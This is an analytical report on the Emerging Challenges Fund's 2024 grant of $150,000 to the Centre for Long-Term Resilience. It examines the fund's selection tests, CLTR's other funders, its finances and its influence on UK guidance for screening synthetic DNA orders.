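# The Emerging Challenges Fund's grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

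## The fund and the think tank

In 2024 the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) granted $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that advises government on extreme risks from artificial intelligence and biology. The ECF pooled donations from the public and spent them on reducing risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy chose the grants and summarized this one as "Advising on biosecurity & AI policy".

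Longview investigates organisations and recommends some of them to major donors. It doesn't charge for this advice because other donors cover its running costs. The ECF let people with much less money follow the same advice. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which promotes giving and runs a donation website, handled the fund's money.

### From donor to grantee

Donations to the ECF through GWWC's website were technically donations to GWWC. Longview stated this on an earlier page for the fund, preserved on a grant-search site as Granted AI's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, and added that all the money was distributed on Longview's recommendation. GWWC took no fee, and the donations went into a common pool.

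Michael Townsend, a researcher at GWWC, saw part of how Longview made that choice. According to *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), Longview started with a long list of promising candidates, many of which it knew through its network of advisers, and narrowed it down. Staff worked through a standard template for each serious candidate, writing out how the project was supposed to reduce risk and what harm it might do, and asking whether someone else would fund the project if Longview did not. An ECF grant also needed a public case that many kinds of donor could follow, and the grantee had to benefit in some way from having many donors.

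In some cases, though, Longview formed its view of an organisation by judging other funders' evaluations, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. It could have done this for CLTR, because Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors, had published a profile recommending CLTR in August 2023, as recorded in EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

It is also unclear who at Longview knew most about CLTR's field. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund's page at the time of its closure, lists four managers: Simran Dhaliwal, the chief executive; two specialists in nuclear weapons policy; and Zach Freitas-Groff, who investigates AI grants. None is a biosecurity specialist. The managers may have been different in 2024, and Giving What We Can states that everyone on Longview's team played some part in the fund's grantmaking.

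Once a recommendation is approved, Longview Philanthropy carries out due diligence. Staff review the organisation's governance, confirm that it is on the relevant register, and ask about any major upcoming changes. The grant is then paid from the fund. Longview writes that "we make a transfer", but the donations belonged to GWWC, so GWWC probably paid on Longview's instruction. The grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions from Longview or the donor. This is Longview's general procedure, and the paperwork for CLTR in 2024 may have differed in detail.

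GWWC runs its own fund for the same kinds of risk, the Risks and Resilience Fund, and in November 2023 it planned to pass half of that fund's budget to the ECF. A donor to the Risks and Resilience Fund could therefore have ended up supporting CLTR through separate decisions by two organisations.

### From the Longtermism Fund to closure

The fund opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important moral aims, largely because so many people may live in it. The two partners describe the fund's origin slightly differently. Longview wrote in its closing notice, "We launched the fund in August 2022", but according to Townsend, GWWC started it and then asked Longview to manage the grants. GWWC also wrote the text for the launch and the grant reports that followed.

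The Long-Term Future Fund already served donors who cared about the same risks, but some of its grants went to small projects that are hard to understand without knowing the field, such as support for early-career researchers. GWWC wanted an option for donors who preferred larger projects that were easier to understand. A think tank with published reports and an office near the ministries fits that description fairly well.

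The arrangement became awkward in 2023, when GWWC began to evaluate the organisations whose advice it passed on to donors, including Longview. GWWC had started the fund it was about to judge and was still writing its publicity. Partway through the evaluation it decided to step back, and in November 2023 it stopped writing the reports so that it could judge more impartially whether to recommend the fund, which it did. Longview took full ownership of the fund, which became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and GWWC wrote to past donors about the change on 28 November. Townsend says the change did not materially affect the grantmaking. At that point GWWC and Longview were still projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, which Townsend disclosed as another conflict of interest.

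The handover matters for the CLTR grant because by 2024 Longview both chose the grantees and wrote the public explanation of its choices. GWWC still took donations and recommended the fund, but it no longer wrote the explanation that donors read.

The fund stayed small. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. The announcement described that year's six grants by theme, without naming the recipients. It put the total Longview had directed in 2025, across all its funds and advice, at over $50 million, of which the ECF accounted for at most 3%.

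Longview closed the fund in 2026. It said that a public fund covering several causes takes "sustained time and attention" to run well, and that its own strength is advising major donors. The 2025 figures make that easy to believe. The fund had thousands of small donors, its own selection tests and its own annual report, but it brought in only a few cents of every dollar that Longview moved. Longview did not cite any problem with the grants.

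The fund stopped accepting new donations, but those already on their way would count towards a last grant round if GWWC received them by 30 September 2026. Longview said more than 2,000 donors had contributed since the launch and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million. For donors who wanted to keep giving, Longview suggested GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth.

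Longview also said that it planned to publish a final grant report later in 2026, but web searches in early December found none. Its 2024 report included updates on the previous year's grants, so the final report may include an update on how CLTR used the money.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR defines extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach". Its examples include natural pandemics, pandemics engineered with the help of AI, and major accidents from the use of AI in critical infrastructure. It also counts nuclear war and extreme climate change, but does not work on them. Its founders complained that ministers and officials spend their days on whatever is politically urgent and so put off problems that build slowly. CLTR thinks fairly cheap changes to how government prepares would make disasters less likely and easier to handle, and it compares the cost to an insurance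 premium.

The think tank is legally Alpenglow Group Limited, a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team*, a page from 2024, lists the same four people as board members that Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, the entry in the UK's official company register, lists as serving directors.

CLTR began as an organisation in 2019, though some accounts say 2021. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the register's data, gives Alpenglow's date of incorporation as 11 November 2019. Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, became a director that day, and three more directors had joined by March 2020. There is some evidence for the later date, since the earliest report on CLTR's own list of past work came out in June 2021 and its earliest annual report covers that year. The company may have taken the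 name CLTR some time after it was formed. CLTR also says it began "five years ago", but that page is undated, so the statement doesn't establish the year.

Mercer trained as a lawyer and came to CLTR from government. He had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, then the UK's aid ministry, and a policy adviser and speechwriter in the minister's office, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The 2024 team page lists one other founder, Sophie Dannreuther, who ran external affairs. She left the board on 31 December 2024, at the end of the year in which the ECF made its grant. Gabriella Overödder, the chief of staff, and Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert who had spent much of his career on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations, had joined the board six weeks earlier.

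CLTR was small but growing quickly. Its team page lists eleven staff, while Endole gives 15 employees for the financial year ending 30 November 2024, up from eight the year before. The ECF was far from the only funder of this growth. Open Philanthropy alone awarded CLTR $5,119,246 in August 2024.

That April, Sophie Rose, then CLTR's senior biosecurity policy adviser, told a parliamentary committee that the think tank had three policy teams (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Her own worked on biosecurity and in the previous year had concentrated on deliberate misuse, including how to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that a supplier notices when a customer asks for part of a dangerous pathogen. A second team, under Jess Whittlestone, worked on AI. The third, under James Ginns, worked on risk management, meaning how a government identifies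 serious risks of any kind and decides who is responsible for them.

Longview's summary of the grant mentions biosecurity and AI but not risk management. CLTR seems to have moved toward those two areas since. Its 2026 job advertisement *Operations Associate* gives CLTR's mission as resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks" and offers posts in two units, one for each. *Strategic Communications Lead*, another advertisement from that year, still lists three policy areas, so the change may be one of emphasis.

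CLTR works mostly with officials directly, whereas many think tanks write mainly for the public and hope that officials will read them. Its office is in Whitehall, the district of London that houses much of central government. It describes its role as giving officials the "extra hands" they lack, which in practice means drafting proposals, running workshops and commenting on policy before it is final. According to the EA Forum's summary of CLTR, it also helps to place outside experts in government jobs.

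According to an update in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work*, between March and May 2024 its AI team was advising officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on how to regulate the most advanced AI systems, and had finished a brief for the department on how AI developers should manage risk. CLTR's AI and biosecurity staff provided the expertise for six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. Staff also joined a round table with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, before an international AI summit in Seoul. CLTR published papers too, but described its current work as consisting largely of "workshops, briefings and reports for the UK Government".

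Much of that work is invisible from outside. Donors can judge a published paper by reading it, but they can't see a comment on a confidential draft, and if the final version improves, the officials who wrote it have little reason to say whose idea it was. This privacy may well make CLTR's method the more effective one, because officials can take advice without any public fuss. But it also makes CLTR an awkward fit for a fund that wanted grantees whose case for impact ordinary donors could follow.

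CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan. That spring it talked to the party in power and also met representatives of Labour, then in opposition, to brief them on how a government might organise its risk management.

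## Checking the amount, date and stated reason

Among the fund's known grant lists, CLTR appears only in the one for 2024, with a grant of $150,000. Longview Philanthropy published the figure when it announced its 2024 grant report, giving the year but no month. Searches found no list of recipients for 2025 or for the final round, so CLTR could have received a second grant.

### The grant rounds

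| Round | Recipients | Total | Grant to CLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 4 | $175,000 | None |
| August 2023 | 5 | $562,000 | None |
| December 2023 | 3 | $170,000 | None |
| 2024 | 10 | $1,293,000 | $150,000 |
| 2025 | 6 | Not found | Unknown |
| Final | Not found | Not found | Unknown |

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) lists the first round of grants: $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, $60,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio, $30,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities and $15,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks for its work on nuclear weapons. In August 2023 Giving What We Can reported five more grants. The largest was $220,000 to ARC Evals, which tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. The rest went to AI researchers at Harvard, two biosecurity groups and a project on how nuclear wars might escalate.

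CLTR probably did not receive a grant in December 2023, though this has to be inferred. A copy of Longview's fund page on Granted AI links to a grant report for that month, but searches did not find the report. The 2024 announcement lists all eight of Longview's 2023 grants. Five match the August round in both recipient and amount, with ARC Evals under its new name, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). The other three are presumably the December grants: $100,000 to the AI safety group FAR.AI, $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, and $20,000 for a project on bias in nuclear decisions at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute.

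Giving What We Can's donation site has a page headed "full list of grants" from the ECF, but the list stops at August 2023 and so leaves out CLTR. Anyone who checks the grant there could easily be misled.

Two of Longview Philanthropy's descriptions of the work it funded in 2025 resemble 2024 grants. "Talent pipelines" into government sounds like the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts there, and talks between the US and China on AI and arms control sound like the Pacific Forum. Longview may therefore have funded some 2024 grantees again. CLTR could be one of the groups working on the governance of advanced AI "in the U.S. and Europe", although Longview would more naturally have written "the UK" for a think tank in Whitehall. This evidence is thin. The 2025 annual report would show whether CLTR received another grant, but searches did not find it.

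### The sums

More than half of the 2024 money, $733,000, went to six civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act. The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000, Horizon and CLTR $150,000 each, and the Pacific Forum $50,000. CLTR received 11.6% of the $1,293,000 total. The six civil society organisations received about $122,000 each on average, so CLTR's grant was a fairly ordinary size for the fund.

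Longview put an asterisk beside the Pacific Forum's amount and explained that the ECF and Longview's partners had funded some projects jointly. CLTR's amount has no asterisk, so the whole $150,000 seems to have come from the ECF. CLTR certainly had other funders, but the asterisk concerns only partners who gave on Longview's recommendation.

The asterisks make the totals less certain, because Longview didn't explain whether a marked amount includes its partners' money. A marked amount is probably the ECF's part alone. Longview's later list marks the 2023 grants to Harvard, METR and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as having received extra money from elsewhere, but the amounts are the same ones GWWC reported in August 2023 as the fund's own grants. If the Pacific Forum is an exception, and all $50,000 came from partners, CLTR's share of the 2024 round rises to 12.1%.

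The listed grants from December 2022 to the end of 2024 total $2.2 million, of which CLTR received 6.8%. Longview Philanthropy states a total of more than $3.5 million, which leaves at least $1.3 million for later rounds. Excluding the $120,000 in marked amounts that no earlier report confirms would raise that remainder to about $1.4 million.

Either figure fits the $1.5 million that donors gave in 2025, since the fund usually spent most of what it raised. By August 2023, for instance, it had raised a little over $750,000 and committed $737,000. The remainder is also large enough to include another grant to CLTR of the same size. If there was no second grant, CLTR received about 4% of everything the fund gave before it closed.

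### Date and terms

"2024" may be the year Longview chose the grant or the year CLTR received the money. The fund had trouble with payment dates before. In December 2022, GWWC wrote that the first grants would go out the following month. In its next report, it said it should not have given a date, because due diligence and the grant agreements were still under way. When that report came out, the fund and its August 2023 grantees were still signing their agreements. Longview could likewise have announced CLTR's grant some time before the money arrived.

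Longview's list doesn't include the month of the grant, so it doesn't show whether the grant came before or after Open Philanthropy's much larger award in August 2024. The case for adding $150,000 would have looked different after that award than before it.

Open Philanthropy stated that its own grant was for three years of general support, which CLTR could spend on any of its work. The ECF reports found in searches don't specify a period for the $150,000 or any restrictions on it. Longview's summary names two broad policy areas and no particular project, so general support is plausible. But Longview may have limited the money to the biosecurity and AI teams, excluding the third team, which works on risk management.

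The fund also had no usual practice that would settle this. Its grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was for one project on discouraging states from building biological weapons. Another grant paid part of the salary of a research director at the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics. METR could use its grant for staff or, if its fundraising allowed, for computing. Townsend also examined an ECF grant in which some of the money depended on how the first year went. CLTR's grant may have had a similar condition or no conditions at all.

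CLTR would normally have signed for the money, and GWWC should have a record of the payment. Anyone looking for the payment in CLTR's accounts would need the amount in pounds. $150,000 was about £117,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for its August 2024 grant.

### Longview's reason

"Advising on biosecurity & AI policy" describes what CLTR does, but not why Longview chose it over other think tanks or settled on $150,000. For that, Longview referred readers to the full 2024 report, which it said contained a summary of each project, its theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the intended result) and the organisation's track record. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page about the fund, also directs readers to the report.

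The fund's 2024 report did not appear in several web searches. Granted AI's copy of the fund page mentions the 2025 report and two reports from 2023, but none for 2024. Longview may have removed the link when it updated the page, or the link may have been lost in copying.

GWWC printed a short statement from Longview with each grant in 2022 and 2023, but for the CLTR grant, searches found only the one-line summary. The older statements explained why Longview liked the work and what the money would buy. Longview said the NTI project was probably the most promising work that NTI's biosecurity programme could not otherwise fund, and that NTI had run similar projects well. Most of the money would pay for a workshop. For the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, Longview cited a "pressing need" for money to support the director's post, and GWWC added that the center's main funders generally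 paid only for direct research.

Even the full report might leave out Longview's doubts. Townsend saw some of Longview's internal reasoning and found that staff almost always considered the case against a grant, but that the public reports omitted it. He attributed this largely to GWWC and urged Longview to be more even-handed. Whether Longview followed that advice in 2024 is unknown.

The internal reasoning also varied between grants. It was usually longer for larger grants, and in at least one case Townsend found very little explanation of the grant's size. GWWC states that the amounts depended on the fund's available money and the grantees' needs. CLTR and Horizon received exactly the same round sum, so it seems unlikely that Longview worked out either figure from a detailed budget, but this is a guess.

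Longview did publish a fuller explanation for the six EU grants. The recipients had been invited to help draft the Code of Practice, which sets out how AI companies can comply with the AI Act. Longview argued that ordinary donors could see the value of this work, that the organisations needed varied funding to stay independent of any one interest group, and that the ECF could pay them quickly when the need was urgent.

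Some of Longview's explanation of the EU grants may well apply to CLTR, because Longview said it wanted those grants to "exemplify the ECF's grantmaking strategy". But Longview wrote that explanation about organisations with a specific task and a short deadline, and it mentions neither in its one-line summary for CLTR. The fund also aimed to find gaps "that other donors cannot or will not fill", but that was an aim for the whole fund and isn't evidence that CLTR had such a gap.

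### The fund's two tests

The fund's selection tests are the closest thing to a public standard for this grant. In 2024 Longview preferred projects that met its usual criteria and passed two tests. The first, a legible theory of impact, required a "compelling and transparent case" for the grantee's impact that a range of donors would appreciate. The second, diverse funding, was whether the project would benefit from having many donors instead of one large one.

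It is less clear how strictly Longview applied them. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, GWWC joined the two with "and/or", so a grantee could qualify by passing either. In 2024, Longview described both as preferences but also said that grantees "must" have the compelling and transparent case, so legibility looks like the firmer of the two.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s theory of impact is that specialists who work closely with officials can help them write better policy on risks they would otherwise put off, and that better policy makes a disaster less likely or limits the damage. CLTR's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) gives its aim as "to transform global resilience to extreme risks". The wording is vague, but a donor doesn't need to understand machine learning or virology to follow the argument behind it, or to be a longtermist to care about the result.

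Transparency is the weaker part, because so much of CLTR's advice is private. The EU organisations, by contrast, were helping to write a specific, named code, so a donor could later read the finished version and check whether it contained what the organisations had asked for.

CLTR probably still passes, because the test requires an understandable case for impact, not proof of past results. Longview also seems to have been comfortable with this kind of work. It described giving expertise to the people implementing the AI Act as "legible", and it funded Horizon in the same round to place experts in government. Townsend pointed out that a rule like this may exclude effective work that is hard to explain. Unlike its published papers, CLTR's less public advisory work comes close to fitting that description.

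In 2025 Longview changed both tests. It wanted the case for impact to be "public" as well as compelling and transparent, which is slightly stricter, at least on paper. It relaxed the diverse funding test. In 2024 it had written that support from many donors was "often" of particular value. In 2025 it wrote that such support "sometimes" benefits certain organisations when they need to show independence from major funders and industry, and that ECF grantees pass the test "often, though not always".

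Granted AI copied a version of the fund page from 2025 or later, which singles out policy organisations as the ones that sometimes benefit. That description fits CLTR, a think tank that advises government on AI, fairly well, but Longview wrote it after choosing CLTR. The 2024 wording is therefore the fairer standard for this grant, and whether CLTR met it depends on who else was funding its work.

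## Judging whether CLTR needed the money

CLTR probably did not need the ECF's $150,000 to keep going. Between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, other funders awarded it about $7.8 million, and at the end of November 2024 it had £3.84 million in the bank. The better arguments for the grant are that it gave CLTR another source of income and may have brought in matching money from Open Philanthropy.

### CLTR's other funders

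CLTR had received over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Since 2023 it has also regularly received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers.

The 2023 grants are easy to count twice because the same $769,000 appears in two sources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, records it as general support in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023), dated 6 December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also lists it in its round for the second half of that year, because the institute and Tallinn both used that round to choose grants.

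The list gives three figures for Tallinn's own part of the round. One is $226,500 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate selection process. The others are $60,000, which the round's advisers finally recommended, and $577,000, an early grant awarded before they had finished. Under the rules, an early grant replaced any smaller recommendation, so the last two figures represent $577,000 from Tallinn, not $637,000. The round's totals support this. Early grants exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million altogether, and the list adds up to that only if CLTR's early grant exceeded its recommendation by $517,000.

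In August 2024, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded CLTR £4 million over three years, or about £1.3 million a year. Tallinn gave another $1,083,000 in a round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) places in the second half of the year.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $803,500 |
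| December 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| 2024, month unknown | Emerging Challenges Fund | $150,000 |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $5,119,246 over three years |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,083,000 |

The ECF's grant is 1.9% of the total in the table. This understates its share a little, because Open Philanthropy's money had to last three years. If we count only one year of that award, CLTR's known funding for 2024 was about $2.9 million, and the ECF gave 5% of it.

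Founders Pledge is not in the table because searches did not find how much it gave CLTR. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* names CLTR as a grantee, so Founders Pledge has given CLTR some money of its own. But it also receives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants on CLTR's behalf, so some of the money CLTR gets from Founders Pledge is Tallinn's.

Tallinn continued to support CLTR after 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $527,000 from him for CLTR in 2025 and $429,000 in 2026. It separately lists another $38,000 in 2025 and $650,000 in 2026.

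### Cash and budget

CLTR's cash rose by £1.08 million in the year to 30 November 2024, according to Endole. It must therefore have started that year with about £2.76 million, well before Open Philanthropy's award. The ECF's grant of about £117,000 was 3% of the cash CLTR held at the end of the year.

Endole shows no turnover for CLTR, and searches found no annual budget. As a rough guess, CLTR would have spent £1.5 million a year if each of its 15 employees cost £100,000, including office space and other overheads. At that rate, its cash would have lasted about two and a half years, and the ECF's grant would have paid for about four weeks.

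CLTR had millions in the bank, but not all of that money was spare. Its liabilities almost exactly matched its assets, leaving net assets of £272. This is probably because CLTR records a grant as a liability until it has done the work the grant pays for. If so, most of the money was already meant for specific work.

CLTR could also have used more money without being short of it. It had nearly doubled its staff in a year, and Open Philanthropy seems to have expected it to keep growing. If Open Philanthropy's matching offer had been fully used, CLTR would have had £10 million: £4 million from the main award, £3 million from other donors and £3 million from the match.

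### The matching offer

Under that offer, Open Philanthropy would add £1 for every £1 that CLTR raised elsewhere, up to £3 million. If the ECF's $150,000 grant qualified, it brought CLTR $300,000 in total and used up about 4% of the match.

Searches found no source showing that this happened. Longview's announcement doesn't mention the match, which may have come after the grant. Open Philanthropy's page doesn't specify which donors counted or whether CLTR had a deadline for raising the money.

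Because of the £3 million limit, the ECF's grant would have brought some of the match forward without adding to it if CLTR was going to raise that much anyway. Tallinn's grant in the second half of 2024 would have used up roughly £850,000 of the limit if it qualified, so the ECF was not the only possible source of matched money.

A successful match would also be worth less to some donors than to CLTR, because Open Philanthropy would presumably have otherwise spent the $150,000 on something else, quite possibly another project on AI or biosecurity. The match would have doubled a donor's effect if they wanted CLTR in particular to grow. Donors who cared about the risks in general would have gained only if CLTR was a better use of the money than whatever it replaced.

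### Many small donors

CLTR advises officials on how to regulate AI, and about two-thirds of the money in the table comes from Open Philanthropy. An official might reasonably wonder whether CLTR's advice reflects that funder's priorities. CLTR would also be in trouble if Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. More donors would help with both problems, and ordinary donors giving a few hundred dollars each have very little influence over what a think tank writes.

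Longview Philanthropy's independence argument for the fund therefore applies well to CLTR, and on that basis CLTR passes the diverse funding test.

The ECF's grant was too small to do much to reduce CLTR's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which provided 66% of the money in the table if the grant is left out and 65% if it is included. Tallinn's award in the second half of 2024 was seven times as large and reduced that dependence far more, although it came from one wealthy person.

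A pooled grant also may not count as support from many people. Longview, rather than the fund's donors, chose CLTR, and CLTR received a single grant. CLTR could truthfully say that thousands of people had given to a fund that supported it, but that is a weaker claim than saying that thousands of people had supported CLTR.

Longview was not fully independent of CLTR's main funder either. Open Philanthropy covered a good deal of Longview's running costs, giving it $15,162,840 for them after an earlier grant in December 2023. Tallinn gave Longview $522,000 in the same 2024 round that supported CLTR. The ECF's $150,000 came from the public rather than Open Philanthropy, but Longview's staff selected CLTR, and anyone who doubted CLTR's independence would probably not find their choice very reassuring.

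### What other funders would have done

Giving What We Can also warned donors that, in many cases, major funders respond to an ECF grant by giving less to the same organisation. If Open Philanthropy, for example, had cut its planned grant to CLTR by $150,000 because of the ECF's grant, CLTR would have ended up with the same amount of money, and the project that received Open Philanthropy's $150,000 instead would have benefited.

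GWWC considered this good, because the major funder can spend the freed money on other work of the same kind, but said that donors with different values might disagree and suggested they check Open Philanthropy's past grants. GWWC's view seems fair for someone who gave to the ECF to reduce catastrophic risks in general, but it is less reassuring for someone who thought Open Philanthropy was neglecting something.

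Funders in this field adjust to each other's grants. In the 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund considered the amounts Lightspeed Grants had already set, to avoid accidentally giving applicants too much. Its advisers also estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to an applicant, so an organisation that already had plenty of money would tend to receive less.

Whether the ECF's grant led other donors to give CLTR less depends largely on when it was made. If it came before August 2024, Open Philanthropy could have reduced its own award to account for it, but $150,000 is only 3% of that award, so the reduction would be very hard to detect. If it came afterwards, Open Philanthropy had already committed its £4 million and had promised to give more when other donors gave, which is the opposite of what GWWC warned about. Tallinn might still have given less in a later round,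 as might Open Philanthropy when its three-year award ended.

Even if another funder cut its support by the full $150,000, the argument about independence would still partly hold, because slightly less of CLTR's money would come from that funder. But CLTR would have no more money than before, so the grant would not have allowed it to do more work.

Longview presumably considered all this, since its staff routinely ask who else would fund a project. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, they also look at the final budget, and at least two of them must consider a funding opportunity exceptional before Longview recommends it. Longview didn't say in its announcement of the CLTR grant what they concluded about other funders, and no answer turned up in searches elsewhere.

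### GWWC's evaluation of the fund

Searches found only one outside review of the fund, which GWWC published in November 2023. Townsend had some private information about every grant the ECF had made by then. For several grants this included almost the whole internal case, and for the rest it was what Longview had told donors. Townsend also saw the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, and documents such as its questionnaires for grantees and its list of advisers. GWWC spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed, much of it on planning and correspondence.

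The findings were favourable. For the ECF grant that Townsend describes most fully, another funder had referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made a clear case that its money would make a difference. Longview had also made forecasts about the recipient of an older grant from outside the fund. Townsend checked these against public information and found that the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected.

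Townsend had reservations too. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. It had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed threshold for funding, though Townsend came to accept that an organisation making so few grants could compare them with each other instead. Townsend also saw only one project that Longview had rejected after a thorough investigation, and so had little evidence of how it turns projects down.

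The most important reservation for CLTR is that, as Townsend accepted, the ECF often paid for projects that someone else would have funded. Townsend therefore thought it important that Longview coordinated well with other grantmakers. The internal documents mentioned cases where Longview and another funder had agreed on amounts together, and Townsend was confident that such contact took place, but did not check any detailed example. This is a significant gap for a grantee with as many large funders as CLTR.

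GWWC recommended the ECF but found no clear reason to think another dollar would do more good there than at the Long-Term Future Fund, or vice versa. It thought money given to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for projects that would otherwise go unfunded, whereas the ECF's grants were more likely to replace funding from Open Philanthropy or one of Longview's major donors.

GWWC's review should also be read with some caution because GWWC started the fund it was reviewing. Townsend acknowledged that GWWC's researchers lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks and had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the technical premises behind the grant they checked most closely.

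The evaluation came out before the CLTR grant, so it gives some reason to trust Longview's methods but does not cover this decision. Giving What We Can hoped to compare the ECF with more alternatives and examine more of its most successful grants in a future evaluation. Its page for the fund already directs readers to the 2024 grant report but still relies on the 2023 evaluation, and searches found no later one.

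## Judging CLTR's policy work

CLTR's best-documented policy influence is on the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It published on the subject in November 2023, and one of its advisers apparently sat on the expert panel that recommended national guidance, which the government then issued. But the guidance would probably have appeared without CLTR.

Anyone judging a case like this can ask four questions:

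1. Did CLTR publish the work, or did it advise in private?
2. Did the government later do something similar?
3. Does an official source credit CLTR?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

A published paper is a dated record of what CLTR wanted, and private advice seldom leaves one. If officials later adopt a similar policy, that alone is weak evidence of CLTR's influence, because they hear the same idea from many people. Credit from officials is stronger evidence but harder to find. It is hardest to tell whether officials would have adopted the policy anyway. A practical way to judge this is to look for other pressure towards the same policy, especially pressure that began before CLTR got involved.

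CLTR's work before the grant bears on whether Longview chose well, since Longview could have looked at it, but the grant didn't pay for it. The month of the grant is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether work from early 2024 came before or after.

CLTR had done a fair amount of policy work by then. It lists policy proposals on AI, biosecurity and risk management from September 2022, a paper on pandemic resilience from February 2023 and one on AI and biological weapons from October 2023.

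### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. In November 2023, CLTR published "Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening: Overcoming challenges with implementation" (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). Searches found the title and date but not the text, so the best account of CLTR's position is the evidence its adviser Sophie Rose gave to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2024.

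Rose described two checks. The supplier examines the sequence to decide whether this customer should have it, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order and a safe enough laboratory. Neither check was compulsory. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promised to do both, but no company had to join. When Lord Rees asked what would stop someone from starting abroad, Rose agreed that screening needed wide international coverage and argued that many countries follow the lead of Britain and the United States.

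So CLTR both published and advised, and its public evidence is detailed enough to compare with what the government did.

The government did something similar. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists among its achievements voluntary screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA and for their customers. The guidance had evidently not appeared when Rose testified, because the other witness, Piers Millett, was still asking for deadlines on the subject. Ministers kept open the option of making it legally binding.

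A year later, the government was still deciding whether to put the guidance on a statutory footing. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (UK Government, 2026) says that officials had surveyed stakeholders to assess uptake and that the government aimed to decide within the next 12 months. The passage gives no uptake figures, so it doesn't establish how many suppliers screen their orders. The Starmer government, which set that aim in July 2026, has since ended, and its successor may have other priorities.

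In 2025 the UK Government credited a panel rather than CLTR, writing that the science department had published the guidance on the recommendation of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, formerly the Biological Security Leadership Council. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Willis said she believed that Rose and Millett were both on this council, and neither corrected her. Millett told the committee that the council had been advising on screening, including how to balance security controls with innovation. At the time he ran his own biosecurity organisation, and he joined CLTR's board later that year.

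This is decent evidence that CLTR contributed to the guidance, but it doesn't show how much, because the panel draws on industry, universities and think tanks, and the government hasn't attributed the recommendation to any one member. Officials do sometimes name a think tank, as in 2026, when the UK Government said that its plans for pandemic modelling would build on research by the Institute for Government. The screening passages don't mention CLTR in this way, which counts slightly against it, though one example doesn't establish much of a pattern.

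There was also plenty of other pressure for screening. The government had already committed to re-examine the issue in its June 2023 strategy, five months before CLTR's piece. An American executive order on AI had set a 180-day limit for drawing up a national framework. The International Organization for Standardization had just issued a standard on making nucleic acids, whose short section on safety and security covered screening, and Millett's organisation was about to launch a screening tool.

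Some kind of British guidance was therefore likely with or without CLTR. The think tank may have influenced the 2023 commitment, since it had published biosecurity proposals at least nine months earlier, but the titles on its list don't show whether those proposals included screening. CLTR seems more likely to have affected the guidance's details or timing than to have caused the government to act.

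Nearly all of this is CLTR's track record from before the grant. CLTR published its piece before the year of the grant, and Rose was advising on screening by April 2024. The ECF's money could have helped CLTR press for a legal requirement afterwards, but the government has not yet decided whether to introduce one.

Rose's evidence also shows how easily a loose comparison between a think tank's recommendations and later policy can overstate its influence. She asked for sustained funding to match the risks, and two years later the government had announced over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Many people wanted more money for biosecurity after Covid-19, so it would be silly to credit CLTR with that.

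A more specific request is a better test. Rose wanted the government to identify, by mid to late 2024, the areas of responsible innovation in which Britain meant to lead, and to draw up a plan for them. By July 2025 the science department had named five priorities, including screening and the combination of AI with engineering biology. This partly matched the request, some months late. But the department said that discussions at the panel had supported its choice, so it is again unclear who persuaded whom.

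### AI-enabled biological tools

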